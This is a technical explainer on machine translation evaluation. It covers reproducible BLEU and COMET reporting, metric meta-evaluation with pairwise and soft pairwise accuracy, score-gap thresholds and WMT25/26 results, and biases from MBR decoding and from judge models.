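These differences matter more because researchers sometimes copy competing systems' scores from earlier papers instead of computing the scores themselves. Marie and colleagues read 769 machine translation papers from 2010 to 2020 that compared at least two systems. Copied scores were rare before 2015 but appeared in nearly 40% of the papers from 2019 and 2020.

Rescoring two WMT systems shows how copying a published score can reverse a result. On the Japanese–English test, NiuTrans scored 26.6 BLEU and Tohoku-AIP-NTT scored 25.5. Lowercasing Tohoku's outputs and the references raised its score to 26.9. A researcher who lowercased the text for Tohoku but copied the published 26.6 for NiuTrans would therefore put Tohoku ahead, even though neither system's translations had changed.

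Readers often can't tell whether this has happened. Post checked seven influential translation papers and could not determine the exact BLEU set-up in four, including the one that introduced the Transformer. Test set names can also be ambiguous, since WMT's 2014 English–German set has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Zouhar and colleagues examined 417 papers from 2021 to 2024 that cited COMET and found at least 50 that reported scores without specifying which COMET model they used.

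Researchers who propose new metrics make the same kinds of mistake. Chen, Belouadi and Eger (2022), in *Reproducibility Issues for BERT-based Evaluation Metrics*, tried to reproduce the published results of four such metrics and found problems with three. BaryScore's developers had reported that its correlation with human ratings on one set of translations was 0.747, compared with 0.698 for an older metric, MoverScore. In the rerun, BaryScore reached 0.748 and MoverScore 0.735, so most of the reported lead came from MoverScore's low original score. MoverScore's developers had changed the preprocessing for two language pairs, which Chen and colleagues learned only by writing to them. SentSim's code read the wrong column of a data file, so it compared the metric with a translation model's confidence in its own outputs instead of with human ratings. With the right column, SentSim's average correlation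 fell from 49.8 to 45.4 on a 100-point scale, below that of methods it had been reported to outperform.

### What standard tools fix

Post released a program called SacreBLEU to remove most of the hidden choices in BLEU. It takes the raw outputs, downloads the references for common test sets and does the tokenising itself. The user never handles the references, which prevents a mistake Post had made in his own work, when stray processing of the references moved scores by half a point. SacreBLEU also prints a signature, a line of short codes that records the settings. Post's example signature is for English–German on the WMT14 test set, and it records case-sensitive scoring, one reference, exponential smoothing (a way of handling n-gram lengths with no matches), WMT's "13a" tokeniser (coded as "tok.13a") and SacreBLEU version 1.2.10. Two BLEU scores with identical signatures are comparable.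 Zouhar and colleagues wrote a similar tool, sacreCOMET, which records the versions of Python and COMET, the numerical precision and the model. BERTScore's developers also supply a code that identifies the settings.

A SacreBLEU signature helps only if researchers report it and readers check it. Marie and colleagues found papers that left it out, and others that compared SacreBLEU scores with scores from other software. Their count ends in 2020, when many papers still didn't use SacreBLEU. *TensorBLEU* (2025), which presents a fast version of BLEU for use during training, treats SacreBLEU as the standard for published scores, though researchers may still depart from it.

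Standard settings can also be wrong for a task. SacreBLEU's default tokenisation would inflate every team's scores on sign-language glosses in the same way, so *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* advises switching it off. The scores are comparable either way if every team uses the same setting.

### Rescoring the systems

The most reliable remedy is to ignore the published scores and compute new ones from the outputs.

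1. Collect every system's outputs as plain text, before any lowercasing or tokenising, and check that they come from the same version of the test set. Release them with the paper so that others can rescore them.
2. Look for empty outputs and outputs in the wrong language. The reference-based version of COMET gave files of empty lines average scores between 0.32 and 0.39, and scored Ukrainian text at 0.797 where the task called for Russian, against 0.853 for the correct language. Zouhar and colleagues recommend setting such outputs to zero before averaging. Use the same rule for both systems.
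3. Score all the systems with the same references, settings and version of one tool. If another tokenisation would be equally reasonable, run that too and report whether the order changes.
4. Compare the older system's new score with its published one. The difference shows how far a copied score would have misled.
5. Report the signature, or write out the settings if the tool doesn't print one.

| Metric | What the report should specify |
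|---|---|
| BLEU | Tool and version, test set, number of references, tokenisation, treatment of capitals, smoothing |
| ROUGE | Tool and version, variant, stemming, removal of common words, recall or F with its β, method for several references |
| BERTScore | Tool version, network and layer, word weighting, rescaling |
| COMET or another trained metric | Checkpoint, package version, numerical precision, whether it used a reference, treatment of empty outputs |

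If the older system's outputs are missing but its developers released the system, the researcher can run it again. Otherwise, the researcher can compare the new system's score with the copied one only if the copied score comes with a full signature that the researcher can match. A score without a matching signature can appear in the paper as background, but it can't support a claim that the new system is better.

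Rescoring does not make the systems' training comparable. Marie and colleagues trained the same English–German system on two versions of the same data, one without sentences longer than 100 tokens and one without sentences longer than 60. The first version produced a score of 30.8 BLEU and the second 26.6. A researcher who had also changed the training method couldn't tell how much of the 4.2-point gap it caused.

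## Judging what a gap in metric scores means

Suppose a researcher scores two translation systems with the same tool, references and settings, and system A leads by 0.8 points. How likely human raters are to agree that A is better depends on the metric. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) estimated this likelihood for gaps of different sizes in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*. If the metric is BLEU, raters would rate A higher in about 60% of such cases, which is not much better than chance. If it is the 2022 version of COMET, with scores multiplied by 100, they would do so in 85–90% of cases.

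Such figures come from testing how well a metric agrees with human judgements, which is called meta-evaluation. The result depends on how researchers measure agreement, which systems they include and how good the human judgements are.

### Correlation

The traditional measure of agreement is Pearson's correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √(Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²)

Here hᵢ is a human score, mᵢ is the metric's score for the same thing, and h̄ and m̄ are the averages. The coefficient is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 if they lie on a falling one, and around 0 if there is no linear relationship.

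A system-level correlation over 12 systems has only 12 data points, while an item-level one may have thousands. But a metric can get a high item-level correlation just by distinguishing easy texts from hard ones, which doesn't help choose between two translations of the same text. WMT25 avoided this by comparing only translations of the same item. It counted how often the metric's result for a pair, either a better translation or a tie, matched the raters' judgment, and treated very small metric gaps as ties.

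### How one weak system inflates a correlation

Here are invented scores for five systems.

| System | Human score | Metric score |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 72 |
| Q | 81 | 71 |
| R | 82 | 73 |
| S | 83 | 70 |
| T | 40 | 30 |

The correlation is about 0.995 with system T included and −0.4 without it. The metric separates T from the others, but T is so bad that this is obvious without a metric. Among the four systems someone might want to compare, the metric tends to give better systems lower scores.

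In *Tangled up in BLEU*, Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) found that outlier systems inflated some metrics' correlations with human scores in WMT's 2019 evaluation. For English–German, BLEU's correlation was 0.97 over all 22 systems and 0.81 without the two outliers. For YiSi-2, a metric that uses no reference translation, the correlation fell from 0.92 to −0.01. An outlier can also make a good metric look bad. From Gujarati into English, YiSi-2's correlation was −0.57 because it scored one poor system too highly, and 0.82 without that system.

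To find outliers, Mathur and colleagues used the median instead of the average, because an outlier distorts the average. They calculated

z = (s − median) / (1.483 × median distance from the median)

for each system's human score *s*, and removed systems with z above 2.5 or below −2.5. In the example above, the median is 81 and the median distance from it is 1, so T has a z of about −28 and the other four stay. The rule looks only at human scores, since a system on which the metric and the raters disagree is evidence about the metric and should stay in. Even so, removing an outlier that the metric got wrong makes the metric look better than it is, so it is worth reporting the correlation both ways.

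Removing outliers leaves few systems, often of similar quality, and a correlation over so few points is unstable. For German-to-English translation, BLEU correlated perfectly with human scores on the systems ranked second to fifth, but the correlation on the top four was −1. Mathur and colleagues found similar swings among small groups of systems at every level of quality. They thought there was too little data to tell whether metrics fail on the best systems in particular, as some researchers had concluded from such drops.

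### Counting pairs

Researchers mostly use metrics to choose between two systems, so a more direct test is to count how often the metric chooses the one that people prefer. Pairwise accuracy is

PA = system pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order / all system pairs

N systems form N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Without ties, PA contains the same information as Kendall's τ, an older measure of how well two rankings agree, because τ = 2PA − 1.

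In the five-system example, the metric orders 6 of the 10 pairs correctly, so pairwise accuracy (PA) is 60%. Four of those six pairs include the weak system, T. Among the other four systems, the metric orders only 2 of the 6 pairs correctly. PA limits the effect of a weak system but doesn't remove it, since T is in only four pairs however bad it is.

It has a different flaw, which is that it treats every pair as equally clear. If raters put two systems 0.1 points apart, the order is close to arbitrary, yet a metric gains or loses as much on that pair as on one with a 20-point gap. Soft pairwise accuracy, proposed by Thompson, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics*, takes account of how certain each ordering is:

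SPA = [2 / (N(N − 1))] × Σ (1 − |pʰᵢⱼ − pᵐᵢⱼ|), summed over all pairs of systems *i* and *j*

The two *p* values come from permutation tests, one on the human ratings and one on the metric's scores. In each of 1,000 rounds, a program randomly swaps or keeps the two systems' scores on each item, then recalculates the difference between their averages. The *p* value is the share of rounds in which system *i*'s lead is at least as large as the real one. A *p* near 0 means that *i* is clearly better, a *p* near 1 means that *j* is, and a *p* of 0.5 means that the scores don't show which is better.

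| *p* from raters | *p* from metric | Credit under PA | Credit under SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.45 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.56 |

In the third row, neither the raters nor the metric can separate the systems, and the pair gets no credit under PA. In the last row, the metric separates the systems with high confidence although the raters found them nearly equal, and the pair gets full credit.

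SPA also separates metrics better than PA does. On WMT's 2022 English–German data, PA gave the 21 metrics only 11 different values, with five metrics tied on one of them, while SPA gave each metric a different value. Over six sets of WMT data, SPA yielded 31% more significant differences between metrics than PA. WMT adopted SPA in 2024, and IWSLT's *Speech Translation Metrics track* used it in 2026.

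A metric that gave all systems the same score would have a *p* of about 0.5 for every pair and earn at least half a point on each, so a metric that carries no information about quality can still get an SPA of 0.5 or more. SPA also rewards a metric for matching the uncertainty in the human ratings. If two systems really differ but there were too few ratings to show it, a metric that detects the difference loses credit.

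### How large a gap people agree with

The largest tests of pairwise accuracy come from Microsoft, which has its translation systems rated regularly. *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021) compared metrics with human ratings on 3,344 pairs of systems. COMET matched the raters' preference on 83.4% of pairs and BLEU on 74.6%. Where that preference was statistically significant, the figures were 96.5% and 88.2%. Even then, BLEU gave the higher score to the system raters liked less on 203 pairs. The median BLEU gap on those 203 pairs was 1.3 points, which many researchers would have published as an improvement.

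Mathur and colleagues had reached a similar view of BLEU from WMT data. When two systems' BLEU scores differed significantly, but by no more than 3 points, raters found no significant difference between the systems in more than half of cases. When the gap was between 3 and 5 points, raters found no significant difference in about a quarter of cases.

*Navigating the Metrics Maze* turned this kind of evidence into a scale for each metric, using 6,530 system pairs. For each size of gap, Kocmi and his co-authors took the 300 pairs with the closest gaps and calculated how often the raters agreed with the metric. They then fitted a smooth curve:

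accuracy = φ₁ / (1 + e^(−φ₂ × gap))

Here φ₂ sets how fast accuracy rises with the gap, and φ₁ is the accuracy the metric approaches when gaps are very large. These are some of the estimated gaps, with COMET scores multiplied by 100.

| Metric | 70% agreement | 80% agreement | 90% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 1.39 | 2.34 | never |
| chrF | 1.00 | 1.63 | 3.05 |
| COMET, 2020 checkpoint | 1.29 | 2.10 | 3.45 |
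| COMET, 2022 checkpoint | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.94 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 (no reference) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

A threshold applies only to one version of one metric. A lead of 1 point on the 2022 COMET checkpoint means more than 90% agreement with human judgments, but on the 2020 checkpoint it means about 65%. Researchers also can't convert one metric's gaps into another's by rescaling them, because metrics differ in the highest agreement they can reach, and no BLEU gap is as convincing as a 1-point gap on the newer COMET.

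The thresholds also depend on how closely the systems are related. When BLEU scores differed by 2 points, they agreed with human raters about 90% of the time for a system and its improved version, but only about 55% of the time for unrelated systems. The paper concludes that nobody should use BLEU or chrF to compare unrelated systems. Some of BLEU's success with related systems may come from how those systems were selected. The 2021 study explains that Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new versions to send to raters, so versions that people might have liked but BLEU scored poorly were never rated. BLEU agreed with people on 99.4% of pairs of successive versions, more than any other metric, but on only 90.7% of pairs of independent systems, compared with 98.4% for COMET.

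In the 2021 data, the range of some metrics' gaps also depended on whether the translation was into or out of English. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to normalise scores so that their distributions line up across languages, which would make averages over many languages fairer.

Thresholds go out of date too. CometKiwi's agreement with raters fell from 84.3% on the Microsoft pairs from 2019–2021 to 74.5% on those from 2022–2023, and BLEU's fell from 73.9% to 61.3%. This may be because the newer systems were closer in quality, but the texts and the rating procedure had also changed. Almost none of the systems were large language models, so the table above is a rough guide at best for systems built today.

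### A significant gap may still be too small

Lavie and colleagues estimated newer thresholds from 14 language pairs at WMT25. The thresholds are how large a gap must be for an 80% chance that it is statistically significant on the metric's own scores, and how large for an 80% chance that human ratings also differ significantly.

| Metric | Significant on the metric | Significant in human ratings |
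|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET, 2022 checkpoint (0–1 scale) | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| Claude 4 as judge | 1.1 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For each of these metrics, the gap has to be three to four times as large to show up in human ratings. A significant 1-point BLEU lead shows that the same system would probably score higher on BLEU for other texts of the same kind, which is a much weaker claim than saying people would prefer that system. The same applies to judge models. A 3-point lead on a 100-point scale with GPT-4.1 as the judge is only half the gap the table lists as necessary for a difference in human ratings.

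With enough test items, almost any gap in metric scores becomes statistically significant, even a small one. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, the average gap between two systems stayed roughly constant as the test set grew, while the *p* value kept falling.

Significance tests are still useful for discarding gaps that are mostly noise. In the 2021 Microsoft data, COMET's agreement with raters rose from 83.4% to 95.1% when the researchers ignored system pairs without a significant COMET gap. But raters significantly preferred one system in 17.3% of the ignored pairs, so a team that drops every idea without a significant COMET gain will lose some good ones.

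### Other tasks and other criteria

These thresholds are all for translation, and the evidence from other tasks is less encouraging. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) found that ROUGE's correlation with human judgements was close to zero on pairs of summarisation systems whose automatic scores differed by the small margins that papers usually report. For systems that turn data into text, *Why We Need New Evaluation Metrics for NLG* (Novikova, Dušek and colleagues, 2017) found that metrics reflected human ratings of single outputs only weakly, though they were more reliable at system level. In grammar correction, human studies have disagreed about which metric is best. Earlier studies had declared GLEU superior to M², but *A Reassessment of Reference-Based Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (Chollampatt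 and Ng, 2018) found no significant advantage for GLEU.

How well a metric agrees with human raters also depends on what the raters were judging. Shayegh, Peter and colleagues (2025), in *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One*, split the errors that WMT's annotators had marked into adequacy errors and fluency errors. In five datasets from 2023 and 2024, the two criteria ranked 26–33% of system pairs in opposite orders, so a metric that gives a single score can't match both rankings on those pairs.

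WMT's overall human score follows adequacy much more closely than fluency. It put 96% of system pairs in the same order as adequacy did, and 76% in the same order as fluency did, so a metric that is good at detecting mistranslations will look better than one that is good at detecting clumsy prose. Annotators may regard mistranslations as worse, but Shayegh and colleagues attribute part of the imbalance to the choice of systems, which differed more in adequacy than in fluency. The same meta-evaluation could favour other metrics if the systems were equally accurate but differed in style. Shayegh and colleagues suggest balancing adequacy and fluency by building artificial systems from selected existing translations.

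### When several metrics agree

Agreement among several metrics is weaker confirmation than papers often take it to be, because the metrics can make the same mistakes. In *Tangled up in BLEU*, more than half of each metric's wrong decisions were shared by all five metrics, and BLEU and TER, another word-based metric, shared 80% of their errors.

In *The Glass Ceiling of Automatic Evaluation in Natural Language Generation*, Colombo, Peyrard and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in dialogue, image description, summarisation and translation. For each item, they calculated the share of pairs of system outputs that two measures ranked in opposite orders, so 0 means identical rankings and 1 means reversed ones.

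| Compared rankings | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Two human criteria | 0.16 |
| Two automatic metrics | 0.20 |
| A human criterion and an automatic metric | 0.35 |

The metrics' scores were more similar to one another than to human ratings. Combining the metrics didn't help much. When Colombo and colleagues trained a model to predict human ratings from all the metrics, its predictions rarely had a correlation above 0.4 with ratings held out from training. Human ratings on the other criteria were much better predictors, even though criteria such as readability and content are meant to measure separate qualities. Colombo and colleagues suggest this is because good systems tend to be good at everything. Another possible reason is that raters who like a text give it higher scores on every criterion.

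Agreement between two metrics is weaker evidence when they share errors. Suppose each metric orders 80% of system pairs correctly. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of pairs and both wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time. If half of each metric's errors are shared, both are right on 70% of pairs and both wrong on 10%, so when they agree, they are right 87.5% of the time, a modest improvement on the 80% for either metric alone.

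Colombo and colleagues studied metrics that predate judge models, and judge models may make different mistakes from word-overlap metrics. Agreement between a judge model and chrF is probably better evidence than agreement between BLEU and chrF. But two judge models may well share weaknesses, and a researcher would have to measure how much their errors overlap to know.

### What the 2025 and 2026 evaluations found

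GPT-4.1, which tied for first place at ranking systems at WMT25, put about 85% of system pairs in the same order as the human raters. Older reference-based metrics beat the judge models at item level, which Lavie and colleagues called surprising and could not fully explain. The texts were fewer, longer and harder than in earlier years, and many of the languages were new to the evaluation.

The WMT26 findings paper is subtitled "Compact open models are competitive quality evaluators". *Hy-MT3* reprints some of its results, covering eight translation directions, in a table alongside the WMT25 averages for the language pairs with references.

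| Metric | WMT25, systems (SPA) | WMT25, items (accuracy) | WMT26, systems (SPA) | WMT26, items (correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | – | – | 0.924 | 0.736 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 0.553 | 0.858 | 0.496 |
| COMET, 2022 checkpoint | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| CometKiwi, 2022 | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

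In 2026 the leading judge models were ahead at both the system and item levels, so the odd result of 2025 did not last. It is hard to say how much the judges improved, because WMT26 replaced its item-level accuracy with a correlation between score differences, which takes their size into account, and the languages and systems also changed. The old metrics' system-level scores rose by about 0.1 or more even though the metrics had not changed, so the 2026 task was probably easier for all of them.

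Advice about metrics can become outdated quickly. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* recommended CometKiwi in early 2024 as the main metric for translation. At WMT25, CometKiwi's SPA was 0.526, barely above the 0.509 of a control program that uses only the source text, not the translation. COMET-style metrics did poorly partly because some teams had tuned their systems to score well on them.

The older metrics depend heavily on good references. Lavie and colleagues compared language pairs where raters ranked the human reference at the top with pairs where they ranked it among the middling systems. With the poorer references, system-level agreement was about 0.15 lower for chrF and BLEU and 0.16 lower for YiSi-1. It was only 0.03 lower for GPT-4.1, which was given no reference, and it was higher for several other judge models.

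In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues report that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters matched human rankings of systems better than traditional neural metrics did. This matters to anyone who can't send confidential texts to a company's servers. But being open or large doesn't guarantee that a model will judge well. In the WMT26 results in *Hy-MT3*, a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B, a larger open model, had an SPA of 0.884, slightly below that of chrF, which only counts matching characters.

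### Errors in the human standard

All these figures were calculated as if the human ratings were correct. Wei and Jia point out that no metric can score perfectly against noisy ratings. Suppose a human study puts 90% of system pairs in their true order. A perfect metric would appear to be 90% accurate. A metric that orders 95% of pairs correctly, with errors independent of the study's, would agree with the study on 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 86% of pairs.

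Single ratings can be very noisy. For *Hy-MT3*, Tencent had ten professional annotators score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100. The ten scores for a translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points. When Tencent ran its own judge ten times, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, which shows that the judge is consistent but not that it is accurate. Experts then revised the annotators' scores and averaged them to make a standard. By that standard, the annotators chose the better of two translations 54.7% of the time on average, and the judge did so 59.9% of the time. If anything, the comparison favoured the annotators, because the standard came from their own scores.

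At WMT25, most translations that people rated received two separate ratings, so the ratings can be checked against each other. Lavie and colleagues measured how well the second set identified the translations that the first had scored below 10 out of 100. The F1 score, where 100% is perfect, was 98% for Egyptian Arabic, a language in which many systems had written the wrong variety, but 24% for Estonian and 13% for Russian. A metric that fails to flag a Russian translation scored below 10 may therefore be overlooking a serious error, or it may only be disagreeing with a harsh score that a second rater would not have given.

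Averaging over many items removes much of this rating noise from system-level scores, but what remains matters most when two systems are close in quality, which is also when a metric is most needed. The agreement figures in this section understate how often the metric is right if its errors are unrelated to the raters' errors, but overstate it if the same things mislead both, such as a fluent translation that leaves out a sentence.

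## Checking whether a metric or judge model favours one system

A metric can agree well with human ratings on average and still rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose every output of systems A and B scores 80 on a metric, but human raters give A's outputs an average of 75 and B's an average of 70. The metric shows a tie, although raters put A 5 points ahead. Neither a larger test set nor a high correlation calculated over many systems would reveal this.

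### When one score stands for different quality

System dependence is the name that von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024), in *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, give to this problem. To measure it, they estimate a function f_k for each system *k*, which gives the average human rating of that system's outputs at each metric score. They also estimate one global function, f_G, from the outputs of all the systems together. Both come from isotonic regression, which fits the closest curve that never falls as the metric score rises. The expected deviation of system *k* is

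ED(k) = average of f_G(m) − average of f_k(m)

where *m* runs over the metric scores of the system's outputs. The second average is simply the system's average human rating, so a positive ED means that the metric overrates the system. The metric's system dependence is the largest ED minus the smallest.

Their main example is XCOMET, a trained metric related to COMET, applied to the Chinese–English translations of 15 systems from WMT's 2023 evaluation. Human raters marked the errors in each translation, which started at 0 and lost points for each error. At an XCOMET score of 0.7, the human scores averaged −5.2 for Lan-BridgeMT's translations and −10.2 for NLLB-Greedy's.

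| System | Human average (rank) | XCOMET average (rank) | ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lan-BridgeMT | −2.100 (1) | 0.889 (2) | −0.820 |
| GPT4-5shot | −2.305 (2) | 0.893 (1) | −0.494 |
| ONLINE-A | −3.785 (6) | 0.856 (8) | −0.027 |
| NLLB-Greedy | −6.574 (15) | 0.831 (12) | 1.996 |

XCOMET's system dependence is therefore 1.996 + 0.820, or about 2.8 points, which is the worst case among the 15 systems. Whether XCOMET favours one of two systems depends on the difference between their deviations. It underrated both of the top systems, but it underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.326 points more. Raters had put Lan-BridgeMT only 0.205 points ahead, so the metric reversed the order. ONLINE-A lost two ranks although its deviation was almost zero, because XCOMET overrated the two systems just below it.

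A noisy metric would produce part of this pattern without favouring any system. When scores are noisy, a very high score is partly luck, so f_G gives the best and worst systems values that are too close to the overall average. It underrates the best and overrates the worst, which is roughly what happened here. This error narrows the gaps between systems but doesn't reverse them. Von Däniken and colleagues measured deviations between splits of a single system's ratings and concluded that the differences between systems were systematic. But splits of one system have the same average quality, so this doesn't show how much of the 2.8 points comes from the narrowing caused by noise.

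### Systems that use a metric to choose their outputs

System dependence can arise when developers used the metric to build one of the systems. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) calls this metric interference. The interference is indirect if developers used the metric in training, for example to select training data or reward high-scoring outputs, and direct if the system uses the metric to choose among candidate outputs each time it runs.

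The simplest direct method is reranking. The system generates several candidate translations, a metric that needs no reference scores each one, and the system outputs the candidate with the highest score. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding works with reference-based metrics, using the candidates themselves in place of the missing reference:

1. The system generates N candidates for the source text *x*, often 20 or more, by picking words partly at random.
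2. The metric M scores one candidate, *h*, against each of the others in turn, treating each as if it were the reference.
3. The average of these N − 1 scores, Σ M(x, h, r) / (N − 1), is the candidate's final score.
4. After doing the same for every candidate, the system outputs the one with the highest average.

Suppose a system has three candidate outputs, X, Y and Z. The metric gives X and Y a similarity of 0.80, X and Z 0.70, and Y and Z 0.84. The system outputs Y because its average similarity to the other two is highest, at 0.82, compared with 0.75 for X and 0.77 for Z.

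Both methods can produce better translations, but they also inflate the metric's score. Suppose the true quality of 20 candidates has a standard deviation of 1 point, and the metric's errors have the same standard deviation and are independent of quality. If both follow bell curves, the candidate with the highest score will, on average, score about 2.6 points above the average candidate. Only half of that gain, 1.3 points, is better quality, and the rest is error that happened to favour the chosen candidate. A second metric with unrelated errors would show a gain of about 1.3 points. If its errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the first metric's errors, it would show a gain of about 2.0.

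Pombal and colleagues tested this on English–Chinese translation with one model, Tower-v2-7B. They compared MBR with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word. BLEURT is another trained metric.

| How the model chose its output | COMET | BLEURT | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 87.22 | 72.89 | 43.23 |
| MBR with COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 39.75 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 38.91 |

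COMET and BLEURT each score the version that used them highest, and each scores the other's version below greedy decoding. Under the thresholds in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, COMET's gain of 1.16 points would correspond to more than 90% agreement with human raters, but Pombal and colleagues think that figure is too high for a system that used COMET. On items where MBR left the chrF score unchanged, the COMET score still rose by almost 2 points on average. This could partly mean that chrF misses real improvements, but Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion between COMET and human scores in data from WMT's 2024 evaluation.

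Judge models have the same weakness. In a Chinese–English test, MBR with the judge Prometheus 2 raised that judge's score from 3.54 to 4.06. The score from a second judge, InstructScore, also rose slightly, but COMET and chrF both fell. An evaluator who checked one judge only against the other would have seen an improvement on both.

Interference through training data was milder. Pombal and colleagues trained copies of a small model, each on 80,000 translation examples chosen from 10 million either at random or by one of three metrics. Each of the three metrics gave its highest score to the model trained on the data it had selected. Most metrics scored all three models above the one trained on random data, so the test supports using a metric to filter training data but can't show which metric is best for it.

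Developers often try to avoid this bias by evaluating with a different metric, but that may not help if the new metric is similar to the old one. At WMT in 2024, a version of Tower-v2 that used MBR with COMET came first in every language pair in the automatic ranking, but not in the human one. On system pairs that included it, COMET had a soft pairwise accuracy of 0.828, the related metric XCOMET 0.820 and MetricX 0.822. ChrF is less closely related to COMET but reached only 0.596, so switching to a less similar metric doesn't help if that metric is weak.

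Pombal and colleagues propose a correction called MintAdjust, which learns to predict COMET's score from other metrics' scores, using outputs that no metric helped to choose. It then replaces the inflated COMET scores with its predictions. Its accuracy was 0.828 in the main test, the same as COMET's, and 0.685 on pairs of strong systems, against 0.678 for COMET. The best of several variants reached 0.866 over all pairs, but picking the best variant after seeing the results probably overstates its advantage.

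### WMT25's automatic and human rankings

The warning in the *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* concerned exactly this kind of system. Eleven of the 36 participating teams reported using MBR. The organisers tried to limit the effect by combining three trained metrics (XCOMET, MetricX and CometKiwi) with two judge models (GPT-4.1 and Command A). For each of the five, they subtracted the median system's score from each system's score and divided the result by the distance between the best system's score and the 25th percentile. They then averaged each system's five results and rescaled the averages so that the best system got 1 and the worst got N, the number of systems. The final score, AutoRank, shows the distances between systems as well as their order, so a system with a score of 4.0 may be in second place.

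Using a mix of metrics gives less protection against favouring one system when that system's training also used a mix. According to Kocmi and colleagues, the developers of Shy-hunyuan-MT rewarded it during training for high scores from a larger version of XCOMET and from DeepSeek V3, which judged translations using the same GEMBA prompting method as the organisers. The table compares AutoRank with the human results for two language pairs. The rank ranges include the human translation as an entrant.

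| System | AutoRank, English–Japanese | Human score (rank) | AutoRank, English–Chinese | Human score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 79.9 (8–12) | 1.0 | 88.2 (2–4) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5 | 85.8 (2–4) | 4.0 | 83.8 (6–11) |
| Algharb | 3.3 | 85.7 (2–6) | 4.2 | 88.4 (1) |
| Mistral Medium | 5.5 | 84.8 (2–5) | 5.0 | 79.9 (12–16) |
| Claude 4 | 5.8 | 79.3 (8–13) | 7.2 | 86.9 (2–5) |

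Shy fell a long way in Japanese but hardly at all in Chinese. In2x, which used MBR, was second in the automatic ranking for Japanese at 2.3, but human raters placed it between 9 and 16. Algharb also used MBR and reranking, but it rose in both languages and came first in Chinese. Mistral Medium rose in Japanese and fell in Chinese. If developers used a metric, that is therefore a reason to check their system's lead, but it doesn't show that the lead is false. A stronger test of Shy would be to train the same system with and without those rewards and have people rate both versions.

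Disagreement between metrics can be a sign that one of them favours a system. For Japanese, XCOMET scored Shy well above Gemini (0.592 to 0.550), while both judge models scored Gemini slightly higher. There was no such disagreement about Shy and Mistral Medium. All five metrics scored Shy higher, but human raters preferred Mistral Medium by almost 5 points.

In Egyptian Arabic, where Shy and many other systems wrote the wrong variety of Arabic, the average hid a sharp disagreement among the five scores. The trained metrics all scored Shy above GPT-4.1. The GPT-4.1 judge and the raters had the same top five systems, and Shy wasn't one of them. The other judge, Command A, scored Algharb highest, although raters gave its translations 3.2 points out of 100. An evaluator who had looked at the five scores separately would have had good reason to ask an Egyptian reader to check the translations.

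### Position and length

The order in which a judge model reads two outputs can affect which one it chooses. Suppose a judge picks whichever output comes first on 15% of items and judges the others on merit, with B winning 55% of those. If A's output always comes first, A wins 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.45, or 53% of the items, and appears better. Randomising the order puts each system first about half the time, so the position bias adds noise instead of favouring A. A then wins about 46% of the items, and B is correctly ahead.

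Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, measured how often judge models change their verdict when the order of two answers is reversed. They tested eight judges on 419 pairs of answers from LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges. The smallest judge, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, while four releases of a much stronger model, MiniMax M2, changed theirs on 12–15%. Across the eight, more accurate judges changed their verdicts less often (a correlation of −0.957), though this result comes from a single dataset.

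The same study tested for length bias by padding answers with a fixed, harmless piece of text. The measured effect was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length bias is harder to remove than position bias because swapping the order of the outputs doesn't change which one is longer. If system A regularly writes more than B, a judge with this bias will favour A in either order. A partial test is to compare the systems on items where their outputs are about the same length. If A's lead disappears there, length may explain the lead, although A may also be better on items that need long answers.

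The code that runs a judge model can add its own position bias. In one of the study's experiments, two judges debated each pair of answers, and when the code could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded a win for answer A. It did not record how often this happened, so Yang, Hou and Yang treat the debate results as only suggestive. Evaluators should count a judge's unreadable verdicts and either exclude them or treat them as ties.

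### Own-family preference

A judge model may also favour its own outputs or those of related models. Pombal and colleagues cite several papers from 2024 that found this, including one on translation. A strong model may score its own outputs highly because they are good, so real quality can be mistaken for favouritism. Having two judges score the same two systems, one from each judge's developer, avoids this problem. If GPT-4.1's lead over Command A is larger when GPT-4.1 is the judge than when Command A is, this suggests that at least one judge favours its own family.

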